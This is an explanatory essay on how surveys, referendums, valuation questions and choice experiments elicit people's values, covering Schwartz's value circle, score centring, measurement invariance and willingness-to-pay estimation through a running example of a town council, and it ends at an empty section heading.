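# How populations' values are elicited by surveys, votes and simulations, and how the stored answers are reused

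## What is being elicited when people are asked what they value?

Value elicitation is the practice of finding out what people care about, and how much, in a form that someone else can use. Survey organisations do it with questionnaires and governments with referendums. Economists ask people what they would pay for things that aren't for sale. Other researchers put participants in an invented situation and record what they do. The results inform decisions about public spending and environmental damages, and some engineers now want to use them for automated systems. Most disputes in the field stem from disagreement about what an answer is evidence of, and whether that thing existed before anyone asked.

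For example, a town council might have money for one project, either lowering what the town hospital charges its patients or cleaning the river. Ruth, who lives there, finds a form from the council in her letterbox.

### Values, preferences, attitudes and moral judgements

A value is something a person treats as worth pursuing or respecting across many situations, such as fairness or security. Someone who values fairness will be influenced by it both when splitting a restaurant bill and when judging hospital charges. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) describes values as the abstract motivations behind our opinions and actions. It adds that how a person ranks their values can change with the setting, so someone who generally puts freedom above safety may reverse the two in a pandemic.

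A preference is narrower and ranks one particular option above another, such as the river above the hospital charges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats it as an agent's comparative evaluation, which separates it both from impersonal claims that one thing is better than another and from one-place terms like "good". An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable stance towards a single thing. Ruth may feel warmly about both projects, which doesn't help a council choose between them if it can afford only one. A moral judgement is a verdict about right and wrong that she would apply to other people as well as herself, for instance that nobody should have to pay for being ill.

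People can easily share a priority for different reasons. Ruth ranks the river first because she cares about wildlife, while her neighbour ranks it first because he owns a café on the bank. They tick the same box, so their answers don't show that they would probably disagree if the engineers proposed a method that saves the fish but permanently closes the footpath.

Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, argues against defining human values as preferences. He says the standard concept of preferences is a black box that maps situations to decisions, so it gives no guidance when the situation is new. His example is American land law, which traditionally gave landowners everything above their land to an indefinite height. After aeroplanes arrived, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. That decision seems reasonable only to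 someone who knows why owners had cared about the air. Sotala also describes a task in which a child points at one of two trays of treats and receives the other one. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and so get two, although they understand the rule. A model built from their pointing alone would represent them as preferring fewer treats.

The council's form is ambiguous in another way. Ruth has a chronic illness and would save a good deal if the hospital charged less, but she thinks the river matters more to the town. She could honestly answer "Which do you prefer?" either as a patient or as a citizen. People's preferences extend to other people's welfare, to justice and to tradition, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that a theory cannot tie preference closely both to what people choose and to what is good for them. *Four Dogmas of Environmental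 Economics* (Sagoff, 1994) argues that economists should give up both the claim that choices reveal preferences and the assumption that people always choose what they expect to benefit them. The council has a practical problem even if Sagoff is only partly right. If Ruth backs the river partly for her neighbour's sake, and her neighbour backs it for his own, adding up their answers as personal benefits counts the neighbour's benefit twice.

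### Ranking options and measuring strength

Suppose 60 per cent of the town slightly prefers lower hospital charges and 40 per cent cares intensely about the river. A count of rankings does not capture this difference in intensity. A ranking is usually written as a function u, which only has to satisfy u(river) > u(hospital) whenever the person prefers the river. The values 2 and 1 therefore represent that preference as well as 900 and 1 do, and the size of the gap between them has no meaning.

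To measure strength, researchers need a procedure that gives the gap a meaning. The classic one, which the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern developed from an idea of the philosopher Frank Ramsey, uses lotteries. Say Ruth ranks the river first, the hospital second and doing nothing last. Set u(river) = 1 and u(nothing) = 0. Now offer her a choice between the hospital project for certain and a lottery that gives the river with probability p and nothing with probability 1 − p, and vary p until she no longer minds which she gets. At that point

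u(hospital) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

She finds the hospital project nearly as good as the river if p is 0.9, and much worse if p is 0.2. The method assumes that she handles probabilities as the theory requires. Because the 0 and the 1 were arbitrary, her 0.9 does not show that she cares as much as a neighbour who also gives 0.9. Comparing the strength of preferences between people requires an extra assumption.

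The question also assumes that the person can rank the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who cannot say whether she would rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda, perhaps even after more thought. A council whose form offers only two options will still get a ranking from such people.

### Answers, votes, and acts inside a simulation

Ruth's reply to the form is a stated preference, because she gives it in answer to a question and her choice has no real consequences. Philosophers disagree about whether such a reply is simply more behaviour to be explained, like her shopping, or a report from the one person with direct access to her mind. Neither side disputes that stated preferences have the advantage of covering options nobody has yet offered.

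If the council holds a binding referendum, the result has real consequences, so in principle Ruth has more at stake when she votes than when she answers a survey. In practice the difference is small, because her single vote will almost never decide the result. The rule for counting votes also affects what the town is taken to want.

The remaining source is what people do inside a simulated situation. Ruth might play the mayor through ten invented years, and in the fourth year a factory upstream applies for a permit to discharge waste. She signs or refuses, and her choice changes the fish stocks, jobs and hospital budget in the game. Her recorded act, or her refusal to act, is an "intervention inside a simulation", which is not an established technical term. It covers several practices, including budget games, role-played emergencies and scenes in virtual reality. These practices developed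 in separate fields and do not share a method, so a finding about one may not hold for the others.

All of these can be compared with revealed preference, which economists infer from choices that have real consequences for the chooser or for others, such as when Ruth donates to the river trust or pays more for a house on the riverbank. Under the simplest rule of inference, X is at least as good as Y for her if she ever picks X when Y is available. A consistency condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, requires that if she picks X when Y is available, she picks Y from another set containing both only if X is also among her acceptable picks there.

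Reasonable people may change their choice between two options when a third appears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dinner guest, Erna, who leaves the last apple in the bowl out of politeness but would take it if there were also an orange. This is not irrational, because taking the last fruit is a different act from taking one of two. Choices also depend on beliefs. If Ruth buys a house on the hill rather than one by the river, she may dislike the river, or she may merely think it will flood. So real choices need interpreting too. The case for using them as a yardstick is that the chooser has to live with the result. Whether answers given without that consequence match real choices is an empirical question, and researchers call the gap between them hypothetical bias.

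### Why anyone collects such data

Purchases show how much people value bread, so no survey is needed. The value of a clean river is harder to measure because the river is what economists call a public good. One person's enjoyment of it takes nothing from another's, and nobody can practically keep people who don't pay from benefiting. A hospital bed has neither property, since only one patient can use it at a time and the hospital can turn others away.

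The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* works through an example about a radio station whose numbers fit the river equally well. Two households would each give up as much as 100 to have it clean, and the cleaning costs 150. Together they value it at 200, so it is worth doing. If they split the bill, each ends up 25 ahead. If one pays everything, that household loses 50 and the other gains 100 for free. If neither pays, both stay at zero. Now look at it from one household's side. When the other contributes, holding back yields 100 instead of 25. When the other does not, holding back yields 0 instead of −50. Self-interested households therefore both hold back, and the river stays dirty although both wanted it clean. (Experiments with real people challenge this prediction to some extent.)

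If the council asks each household what the river is worth to it and taxes accordingly, Ruth has a reason to name a low figure and hope that others are more honest. If the council promises that her answer will not affect her tax, and she wants the river, she has no reason not to name a huge figure. This is the problem of preference revelation. The economist Paul Samuelson, in *Diagrammatic Exposition of a Theory of Public Expenditure*, claimed to have shown that no decentralised market or voting mechanism could reach or compute the best level of spending on such goods. The problem is one of motive, so it would remain even if everyone knew exactly what they wanted.

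Policy makers also need to weigh unlike benefits. Lower charges are already measured in money but otters are not, so a council that compares costs with benefits must put them on one scale or admit that its comparison is informal. Sometimes a court makes such valuation necessary. *Valuing Environmental Resources* (Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1992) describes a 1989 American appeals court ruling that gave people's stated valuations equal standing with evidence from their choices in assessing damage to natural resources. The ruling also accepted "nonuse" value, meaning what a place is worth to people who make no use of it. Market data don't capture this value, so asking people is almost the only way to find it out.

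Some designers of automated systems also want this information, so that the systems respect the values of the people they affect. Liscio and colleagues divide the work into identifying which values matter in a context, estimating how each person ranks them, and combining the rankings into a collective one. They consider questionnaire answers incomplete and hypothetical, so they would rather start from behaviour. But they concede that behaviour alone seldom shows which value lay behind it, as with the café owner, so they also want to record the reasons people give for their actions. This still means asking people questions, but the questions may be better, since "why did you vote for the river?" concerns something Ruth has actually done.

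### Reading values off, or making them up

On one view, Ruth has a valuation of the river before the form arrives, and the form reveals it. *Knowing What You Want* (2011) calls a version of this view "an article of faith" among students of value: people hold reasonably well-defined opinions, and careful questioning is a neutral tool for eliciting them. On the rival view, people form their preferences at least partly while answering.

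In *The Construction of Preference*, the psychologist Paul Slovic uses an old joke about three baseball umpires to separate three views of preference. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, much as a person might report her temperature, perhaps with some error. The second calls them as they are, as a person recites the multiplication table. The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them," which corresponds to the view that preferences form when people are asked about them. Slovic largely agrees with the third. His evidence comes from testing whether two equivalent ways of asking produce the same order of preferences, as they should if the preferences already exist. Psychologists call this consistency procedure invariance.

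Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic ran the test in a Las Vegas casino. One bet gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both have an expected value of 9 chips. Players first chose between the bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each. They chose the two bets about equally often, but of those who chose the safer bet, 87 per cent put a higher price on the riskier one.

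The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the result with better incentives and a list of thirteen possible objections, but the reversals persisted. A later study by Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman traced 90 per cent of the reversals to the change of procedure and 10 per cent to circular preferences. Most occurred because people overpriced the bet with the big prize, probably because a question about money draws attention to the money in the options. When the researchers replaced cash prizes with things like cinema passes, the rate of reversals fell from 41 to 24 per cent.

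The effect found with gambling chips also appears when people value environmental improvements. Gregory and colleagues report experiments that compared better air quality with improvements in consumer goods such as cameras. The consumer goods did better when people named a price for each, but cleaner air did better when they chose between the two. A council could therefore get either project ranked first by choosing which kind of question to ask, without lying.

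However, preference reversals did disappear in some experimental markets where people faced the same kind of decision repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency. This suggests that people can form stable preferences with practice. Ruth has bought bread thousands of times, but she has never bought a clean river, so the council may be asking about a preference she hasn't had the practice to form.

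In another experiment that Gregory and colleagues describe, respondents rated the loss to society from a death by each of 34 causes as a multiple of a standard loss. The standard was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another. If people had started with a money value for such deaths, the two groups' multiples should have differed a hundredfold. They were almost identical: 0.91 and 0.89 for a death from alcohol, with a correlation of 0.94 across all the causes. The dollar values were plainly an artefact of the question, but the ordering of the causes reappeared in a new group of people, which suggests that it is stable.

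That fits a position between the two pictures, which Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012) take in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*. They hold that people cannot know what they want in every possible situation and must build specific preferences from more basic values. Ruth may have cared about wildlife for thirty years and still have no figure for the river until somebody asks for one. This seems the best reading of the evidence so far, though the word "labile" suggests that the basic values may change too.

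What the council should keep on file depends on which view it takes. Say Ruth writes that she would pay $40 a year for the river. If she was reporting a value she already held, the council can store the figure with a date and a margin of error, and treat the wording of the form as a source of noise to correct for. It could also reasonably compare the $40 with a figure from a survey that used another method. If she worked the figure out on the spot, the form partly shaped it, so the council needs to keep the exact question, the options on offer, the information in the leaflet, and whether she was asked to name a price or make a choice. Without those details, nobody can tell whether her answer is relevant to next year's decision about the lake. On the middle view, the council should also keep her reasons, since her concern for wildlife is more likely than the $40 to apply to the lake.

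## How do questionnaires measure values?

If Ruth's concern for wildlife is more likely to apply to the lake than her $40 is, the council might do better to ask about that concern directly. Social scientists have tried this for about fifty years, using questionnaires about general goals such as security, pleasure or equality, with no mention of a river or a price.

### From Rokeach's lists to Schwartz's circle

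The social psychologist Milton Rokeach published the Rokeach Value Survey in 1973. It consists of two lists of 18 values each. "Terminal" values are states a person would like to reach in her lifetime, such as family security, a world at peace or salvation. "Instrumental" values are ways of behaving, such as honesty, courage or obedience. Respondents rank the values in each list by their importance "to YOU, as guiding principles in YOUR life".

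Ranking stops people from declaring everything important. But it doesn't record intensity, so someone who cares passionately about all 18 values can produce the same ranking as someone who cares little about any. It is also hard work, because a full order of 18 items settles 153 pairwise comparisons. Keith Gibbins and Iain Walker raised other objections in 1993. They thought Rokeach had used inadequate criteria to cut down his initial list of several hundred values, which he took from 130 people and from the literature. They also suspected that people may understand the same word differently. "Freedom" might mean low taxes to one person and the right to demonstrate to another.

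The psychologist Shalom Schwartz instead derived his list from a theory of what humans need to survive, which he describes in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (2021). People have to look after their bodies, coordinate with each other and keep their groups going. Values are the motives that serve these needs, so he expects people in every culture to recognise them. He originally distinguished ten: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation (novelty and challenge), self-direction (independent thought and action), universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature), benevolence (the welfare of people one knows), tradition, conformity and security.

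The order of the list matters because the values form a circle, in which security sits next to power. A person can pursue neighbouring values in a single action, but opposite values conflict. For example, taking credit for a colleague's work may serve achievement and power, but it goes against benevolence. Schwartz regards the circle as continuous, so researchers can divide it into as many values as they find useful, and he and his colleagues later divided it into 19. The finer version would help Ruth's council because it separates protecting nature from tolerating people who are different, which the original ten values combine under universalism.

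If religious people rate tradition especially highly, the circle predicts that the link between values and religiousness will weaken step by step in both directions from tradition. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, report the correlations for 54,673 adults in 29 countries from the European Social Survey, a recurring survey of representative national samples. The correlation with religiousness was 0.33 for tradition. In one direction it fell to 0.16 for conformity, 0.15 for security and 0.02 for power and achievement. In the other it fell to 0.09 for benevolence and universalism, −0.03 for self-direction and −0.07 for stimulation. Hedonism, where the two routes meet, had the lowest correlation, −0.10. Most of the correlations are weak, but their order is what Schwartz predicts. The theory also has support outside Europe. Wang, Zhu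 and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, recovered the 19 values from the answers of 9,590 Chinese participants.

Schwartz's first questionnaire, the Schwartz Value Survey, has 57 abstract terms such as "equality" and "wealth". Respondents pick the most and least important, then rate the others on a scale from −1 ("opposed to my values") to 7. He assumed that people have abstract values in mind and can report them. For the Portrait Values Questionnaire, he assumed only that people can recognise their values in someone else. A respondent reads a description of a person, such as "It is important to her to have a good time", and marks how similar that person is to them on a six-point scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all".

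The European Social Survey used a version with 21 portraits, which takes two to five minutes. GESIS, a German social science institute, lists three portraits for universalism and two for each of the other nine values, and a person's score on a value is the average of those answers. Schwartz reports a statistic called alpha, which approaches 1 as answers about the same value rise and fall together more closely. It averages 0.57 for the 21-portrait version and 0.77 for the ten values in a newer version with 57 portraits. Random errors largely cancel in an average over a thousand people but not in one person's score, so a council that stored Ruth's conformity score from two portraits would have an unreliable record of her.

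Rokeach's and Schwartz's lists overlap more than their origins suggest. *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey* rebuilt eight of Schwartz's values from Rokeach's items, using data from a Dutch internet panel. Their arrangement closely matched the one from the 21 portraits, with a congruence of 0.97 (1 means identical).

### Centring the answers

People use rating scales differently, and some rate nearly everything high. Researchers who use Schwartz's questionnaires therefore usually "centre" the ratings by subtracting each person's average from each of their ratings. In the European Social Survey, 1 means "very much like me", so researchers first reverse the scale to make 6 mean most important.

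Suppose Ruth rates benevolence 6 and achievement 5, and her overall mean is 5.5. Her neighbour rates them 4 and 2, and his overall mean is 3. After centring, Ruth scores +0.5 for benevolence and −0.5 for achievement, while her neighbour scores +1 and −1. He now has the higher score for benevolence, although he rated it lower than she did.

Schwartz defends this by arguing that behaviour depends on trade-offs between values. If the neighbour has to choose between helping a friend and getting ahead at work, the two-point gap between his ratings probably predicts his choice better than his reluctance to give high marks. There is also evidence that acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content, distorts raw answers. Borg and Bardi describe a study of personality questionnaires in which the answers of people with little formal education showed the expected five factors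 only after the researchers subtracted each person's mean.

Centring discards a person's general level, so someone who marks 6 for every item and someone who marks 2 for every item both get a row of zeros. The neighbour's mean of 3 could reflect caution with the scale, or he may care less about all of these things.

Borg and Bardi think the mean that centring removes contains real information. In the European Social Survey, it correlated at 0.22 with having a sense of direction in life and at 0.24 with feeling positive about oneself. They suggest that people with high means are more guided by values in general. Centring also cut the correlation between self-direction and a sense of direction from 0.23 to 0.11. However, people who agree with every portrait may also agree that they feel positive about themselves, so a habit of agreeing could explain part of these correlations. The mean also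 correlated at 0.14 with health, which respondents rated from "very bad" to "very good". This is evidence against agreement as the whole explanation, but a general tendency to give positive answers could still account for the result.

Centring has another side effect that matters for the theory. Among the raw ratings, 98 per cent of the correlations between the ten values were positive and the lowest was −0.04, so there was hardly any sign of people who prize power caring less about benevolence. Conflicts appear after centring, but some would appear even in random numbers. If each person's ten scores sum to zero, and all ten have the same variance σ², the average correlation r between them has to satisfy

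0 = 10σ² + 90rσ², so r = −1/9, or about −0.11.

A negative correlation between two centred values is therefore weak evidence of a conflict unless it is clearly larger than that. The circular order is better supported, because Borg and Bardi found it in all six of their samples with both raw and centred ratings. It is better to store the raw ratings, because later users can centre them in seconds but cannot recover them from centred ones.

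### The World Values Survey's two dimensions

The World Values Survey began in 1981, has covered over 120 countries and has an eighth wave planned for 2024 to 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey (WVS)*. Schwartz began with a theory of human needs, whereas the political scientist Ronald Inglehart looked for patterns in the survey's answers. He used factor analysis, which searches for a few underlying dimensions that account for the way answers to different questions vary together. *Exploring the Unknown* (2011) reports that two dimensions accounted for over half of the variation between countries in more than twenty variables. Researchers found the same two dimensions when they repeated the analysis on later data with 23 additional countries.

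One dimension runs from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression values. *Inglehart's values*, from the Institute for Futures Studies, lists the five indicators used to measure each. Those for traditional values concern the importance of God, whether abortion can be justified, national pride, respect for authority, and the qualities children should learn at home. For self-expression values, interviewers ask about happiness, signing petitions, whether homosexuality can be justified, and whether most people can be trusted. They also ask which national goals matter most, with order and fighting inflation on one side and free speech and a greater say for citizens on the other.

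The children's question becomes a number by simple arithmetic. In the coding that the University of Denver's *World Value Survey Data* gives, each quality counts 1 if the respondent picks it and 2 if not, and the index is

(religious faith + obedience) − (independence + determination).

Picking only faith and obedience from these four gives a score of (1 + 1) − (2 + 2) = −2, while picking only independence and determination gives +2.

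Several of these questions do not ask about values in the sense of things worth pursuing or respecting. Happiness is a state, signing a petition is an action, and trust is partly a belief about what other people are like. The questions are grouped into one dimension because countries with happier people also tend to have more petition signers and more tolerance of homosexuality. This pattern across countries doesn't reveal much about an individual, who could be happy and tolerant but trust nobody and never have signed a petition.

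Christian Welzel, a political scientist, worked with Inglehart on the "cultural map" that places countries on these two dimensions. The 2023 edition covers 111 countries and societies, according to Leuphana University's *New World Values Survey* (2023). The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes the drift towards secular and self-expressive answers as "an emancipatory moral progression". The survey can document the drift, but calling it progress is a moral judgement that many respondents who scored as traditional would reject.

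### Who answers

All these averages describe a population only if the respondents resemble it. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection above zero, because the researchers draw the names at random from something like an address register. This allows them to calculate the likely error. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p give some answer, the usual 95 per cent margin is

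1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.4 and n = 1,000, this is about 3 percentage points. The size of the population barely affects it, so a sample of 1,000 is almost as precise for a country as for a town.

Suppose a region of a million adults, 40 per cent of whom put the river first, posts the question on a website that anyone can use. River supporters are keener, so 30 per cent of them reply, compared with 10 per cent of the others. That makes 120,000 replies for the river and 60,000 against, or 67 per cent in favour. The formula gives a margin of 0.2 points for 180,000 replies, but the result is wrong by 27 points. If everyone were twice as likely to reply, there would be 360,000 replies, with 67 per cent still in favour. The random sample of 1,000 would be far more accurate, provided the people selected answered.

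In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* received over two million ballots from its readers and from people listed in telephone directories and car registrations. The ballots indicated a comfortable win for Alf Landon over Franklin Roosevelt, but Roosevelt carried 46 of the 48 states.

Weighting can partly correct for a sample that doesn't match the population. Suppose half the region's adults are under 40, but only 300 of 1,000 respondents are. If 60 per cent of the younger respondents and 30 per cent of the older ones favour the river, the unweighted figure is 39 per cent. Counting each younger respondent as 0.5/0.3 = 1.67 people and each older one as 0.5/0.7 = 0.71 raises it to 45 per cent. Weighting also makes the estimate less precise, because the weighted sample is only about as informative as 840 equally weighted people.

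Weights can only correct for characteristics that researchers have measured in the respondents and know for the population. People replied on the region's website because they cared about the river. If this happened equally in every age group, weighting by age would leave the 67 per cent unchanged. Random samples have this problem too, since many of the people selected refuse, and researchers then have to assume that those who refuse resemble respondents of the same age, education and so on.

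A sample can be good enough to test a questionnaire even if it is useless for describing a population. One of Borg and Bardi's samples was 69 British university students. Their answers produced Schwartz's circle of values, but their average rating of hedonism is not a reliable estimate of the British average.

### Wording, order and the wish to look good

In a 1940 experiment in the United States, Donald Rugg compared two wordings of a question about public speeches against democracy. When interviewers asked whether the country should allow such speeches, 62 per cent said no, but when they asked whether it should forbid them, only 46 per cent said yes. Not allowing a speech has the same practical effect as forbidding it, but "forbid" sounds harsher.

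Value questionnaires have the same weakness. In the Dutch comparison of Rokeach's items with Schwartz's portraits, self-direction ranked clearly higher on the 21 portraits than on the other lists. The researchers traced the difference to a single item, about making one's own decisions and being free, so a report that the Dutch prize self-direction would have depended a good deal on that item.

Earlier questions can change later answers too. In 1948, Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should admit communist reporters who would send home the news as they saw it. When this question came first, 36 per cent said yes, compared with 73 per cent when it followed a question about letting American reporters into Russia. The earlier question presumably made people think about fairness. This fits the view that people build specific opinions from more basic values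 when they are asked. Because of this effect, an answer needs to be stored with the questions that preceded it.

People also change their answers to look good, which psychologists call social desirability. Stanley Presser and Linda Stinson found in 1998 that about a third fewer Americans claimed to attend religious services weekly when they answered on their own instead of to an interviewer. Borg and Bardi cite work by Jia He and Fons van de Vijver, who followed people over time and advised against adjusting scores for this habit because response styles overlap with personality and values. Someone who values conformity may well want to please an interviewer, so the adjustment could remove some of the conformity that the researcher is trying to measure.

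The European Social Survey is replacing interviewers with online and paper questionnaires, and its researchers have rewritten the value portraits for Round 12 (2025–26). *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) describes the new version, which has 20 items instead of 21, most with one sentence instead of two, and a single gender-neutral wording instead of separate ones for men and women. An old item for self-direction described someone who thinks up new ideas, is creative and likes to do things in their own original way. The new one describes someone to whom it is important "to develop their own opinions". A respondent could easily say yes to the new item and no to the old one. Sommer and colleagues accept that old and new scores are not directly comparable. They expect the relative importance of values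 to stay much the same, but did not yet have data to check this.

They also report interviews, held in Arabic, German and Russian, with 21 people in Germany about how they understood the new items. Most had no trouble. But some Ukrainian refugees asked whether to answer as they were before the war or as they were now, and one comment was that it was unclear which state the item about a strong state referred to. The researchers added the word "now" to the introduction and told translators that "the state" is the one where the respondent lives.

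### Whether a question means the same everywhere

The refugees' confusion is a small case of a problem that affects every comparison between countries. Researchers usually model an answer as

answer = τ + λ × value + error,

where λ is how strongly the answer responds to the underlying value and τ is a starting level. They then test for measurement invariance, meaning that the model works the same way in each country. Configural invariance requires the same items to belong together everywhere. Metric invariance adds that λ is the same, and scalar invariance that τ is the same too. Take two countries whose people value security equally, at 4, with λ = 0.8 in both. If τ is 1 in one country and 1.5 in the other, perhaps because the translation sounds milder, the average answers are 4.2 and 4.7. A league table would then show a difference in values that doesn't exist.

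The 21 portraits did poorly on these tests. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* reports that several studies of the European Social Survey could separate only seven of the ten values, because some neighbours on the circle overlapped. For those seven, Eldad Davidov and colleagues established metric but not scalar invariance, which puts comparisons of country averages in doubt. Schwartz reports that all ten values were distinct in 79 per cent of 71 samples, but his method maps the items as points and looks for separate regions, which can succeed even when τ differs between countries. Such differences are a serious problem because most societies put the values in a similar average order, as Schwartz reports in *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012). If the real differences between countries are modest, even a modest difference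 in τ can outweigh them.

Welzel refined self-expression values into an index of "emancipative values", but Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, found that its scale isn't comparable across countries or cultural regions either. Rudnev (2016), in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, recalls that when he and Hermann Dülmer tried to test the self-expression index, there was so much non-invariance that his models never reached a solution.

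Welzel and Inglehart (2015), in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, reject the test itself. They argue that researchers should judge a measure by its links to other things, such as a country's institutions, and that these links can be strong even if individuals' answers to its items don't correlate. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance?*, added a mathematical argument. Answer scales have a top and a bottom, so in a country where nearly everyone is at one end, the answers can hardly vary. On a yes/no question, the variance is 0.25 where half the people say yes, but under 0.05 where 5 per cent do. Answers that barely vary cannot covary much with other answers, however well people understand the question. Items will then seem to be related differently in different countries merely because the averages differ.

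Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues replied in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that Welzel's side treats the index as "formative" without sufficient theoretical argument. A formative index is like a decathlon score, which adds up running and throwing results whether or not good runners throw well. On the usual "reflective" view, the answers all reflect one underlying value, so they should correlate. Welzel and two colleagues responded in *Against the Mainstream* that they had proved their arithmetical point.

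They may be right about the arithmetic, in which case a failed test doesn't prove that people understood the questions differently. But ranking countries requires assuming that people understood them alike, and the arithmetic doesn't support that assumption. Links to institutions don't establish it either. Sokolov found that the emancipative index mixes several dimensions with different ties to political outcomes, so one of them could be producing most of the link with democracy. Better evidence would come from asking people in each country what they took the questions to mean. The interviewers did this with the refugees in Germany and needed only 21 interviews to find that "the state" was ambiguous.

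## How do researchers find out what people would give up for what?

Ruth could mark all 21 of Schwartz's portraits "very much like me", because rating one value highly doesn't require her to rate another lower. But the council needs to know how much of one good thing people would give up to get more of another, so researchers ask questions that make people trade some of one for more of the other.

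Researchers can ask people to compare very different things. In one American survey, 896 people weighed goods such as the ability to climb a flight of stairs against the knowledge that their country upholds democratic norms. AlphaGalileo's press release *Climbing Stairs or Supporting Democracy* reports that their valuations were surprisingly coherent. Most economists, though, ask how much money people would give up, because a council can compare that sum directly with a project's cost.

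### Yes or no at a single price

In contingent valuation, respondents read about a project and its effects, then say whether they would pay for it. In the early 1970s, economists let respondents name the sum themselves. In 1979, Richard Bishop and Thomas Heberlein introduced a format in which researchers set a price and the respondent answers yes or no. The price varies at random between respondents, and for public goods the question is usually a vote on a tax. *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation* (Whitehead, Haab and colleagues, 2025) describes a consensus that this single yes-or-no question is the "gold standard".

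The format is popular because it removes Ruth's reason to misstate what the river is worth to her. Suppose it is worth $40 a year, and the council proposes a tax of $25 on every household. She should vote yes, because if the measure passes she gets something worth $40 for $25. If the tax were $60, she should vote no. Economists call such a question incentive compatible, meaning that she can't do better than to answer truthfully.

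This works only if everyone has to pay when the measure passes and respondents believe that their answers could affect the decision. A voluntary donation doesn't meet the first condition, because Ruth could say yes to get the appeal started and then leave the giving to others. Yet 22 per cent of the articles that Whitehead and colleagues examined used donations. Honest voting also doesn't guarantee that people would pay what they say they would.

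The price of this honesty is information. Ruth's yes at $25 looks the same as a yes from someone who would pay $500. Researchers therefore have to reconstruct the average from the share of people who accept each price. Say 70 per cent accept $10, 50 per cent accept $20 and 20 per cent accept $40. Then 30 per cent of people value the river at less than $10, 20 per cent at $10 to $20, 30 per cent at $20 to $40, and 20 per cent at $40 or more. Counting everyone at the bottom of their range gives a lower limit for the average, known as the Turnbull estimate:

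0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 40 = $16.

For a best guess instead of a lower limit, researchers could use the middle of each range. The first three groups then contribute $13.50, but the top group's range has no upper limit and so no middle. Researchers would have to assume an average for that group, which the survey didn't measure. Assuming $40 gives a result of $21.50, and assuming $100 gives $33.50.

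Whitehead and colleagues first compared six methods of calculation on a textbook exercise about turning farmland back into wetland for migrating birds. The share of yes answers falls steadily from 91 per cent at $5 to 2 per cent at $50, and all six methods gave values between $18 and $21. They then reconstructed 120 real data sets from 51 articles. In 22 per cent of the comparisons between prices, more people accepted the higher price than the lower one. Near the top of the price range, an average of 23 per cent still said yes. One common method gave a negative value in 18 per cent of the data sets, as if people would have to be paid to accept the improvement. The Turnbull estimates averaged 332, while two other methods averaged over 1,000, though these averages mix currencies, so only the contrast is meaningful. With data like these, the choice of method could decide whether a project appears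 to be worth its cost.

Contingent valuation also prices the project as a whole. If Ruth votes for the river project, the council doesn't find out how much of her support is for the fish and how much is for the footpath.

### Choice experiments

A choice experiment splits a project into features and gives each feature several levels. For a regional government that wants to plant a forest, the features might be its area (1,000, 2,000 or 3,000 hectares), whether the public can walk in it, and the yearly cost to each household (10, 25, 50 or 80 euros). That makes 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 possible forests and 276 possible pairs. Each respondent sees perhaps eight pairs and picks one forest from each.

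The researchers assign the levels at random, or use a design that keeps the features from varying together. In real choices, features usually do vary together. If the houses near a forest also have large gardens, researchers can't tell from the prices whether buyers were paying for the forest or the garden. In the experiment, large forests are cheap as often as they are expensive, so researchers can estimate the effects of area and cost separately.

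To analyse the choices, researchers give each option a value V, which is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights. They assume that a person's liking for an option is V plus a random part, which covers everything the researchers didn't measure. If the random parts are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve (the "extreme value" distribution), the probability of choosing A over B is

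P(A) = exp(V_A) / (exp(V_A) + exp(V_B)).

Under this rule, called the logit rule, the chance of choosing each option depends only on the difference between the two values, and when the values are equal each option has a 50 per cent chance. A computer then searches for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable.

Suppose the estimated weights are 0.8 per 1,000 hectares and −0.04 per euro. A 3,000-hectare forest that costs 50 euros has a value of 2.4 − 2.0 = 0.4. A 1,000-hectare forest that costs 10 euros has a value of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, so the model predicts that people will split evenly between them. If the cost of the larger forest falls to 25 euros, its value rises to 1.4 and its predicted share to 73 per cent.

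Willingness to pay is the cost that exactly cancels the benefit of an improvement. An extra 1,000 hectares adds 0.8 and each euro subtracts 0.04, so people would pay 0.8/0.04 = 20 euros a year per 1,000 hectares. The first two forests tied because the larger one has 2,000 more hectares and costs 40 euros more. The ratio is more meaningful than either weight, because large weights can come from strong preferences or merely from consistent answers. If respondents were tired and chose more erratically, both weights might halve to 0.4 and −0.02, but the ratio would still be 20 euros.

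*Public participation in crisis policymaking* (Mouter, Hernandez and Itten, 2021) distinguishes two ways of presenting the options. In an unlabelled experiment, respondents see only the policies' features, so researchers can apply the weights to policies that nobody has proposed yet. In a labelled experiment, respondents also learn what each policy is, so they can object to it for reasons that the listed features leave out, as Ruth might if the forest were going to cover a village.

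### What the weights assume

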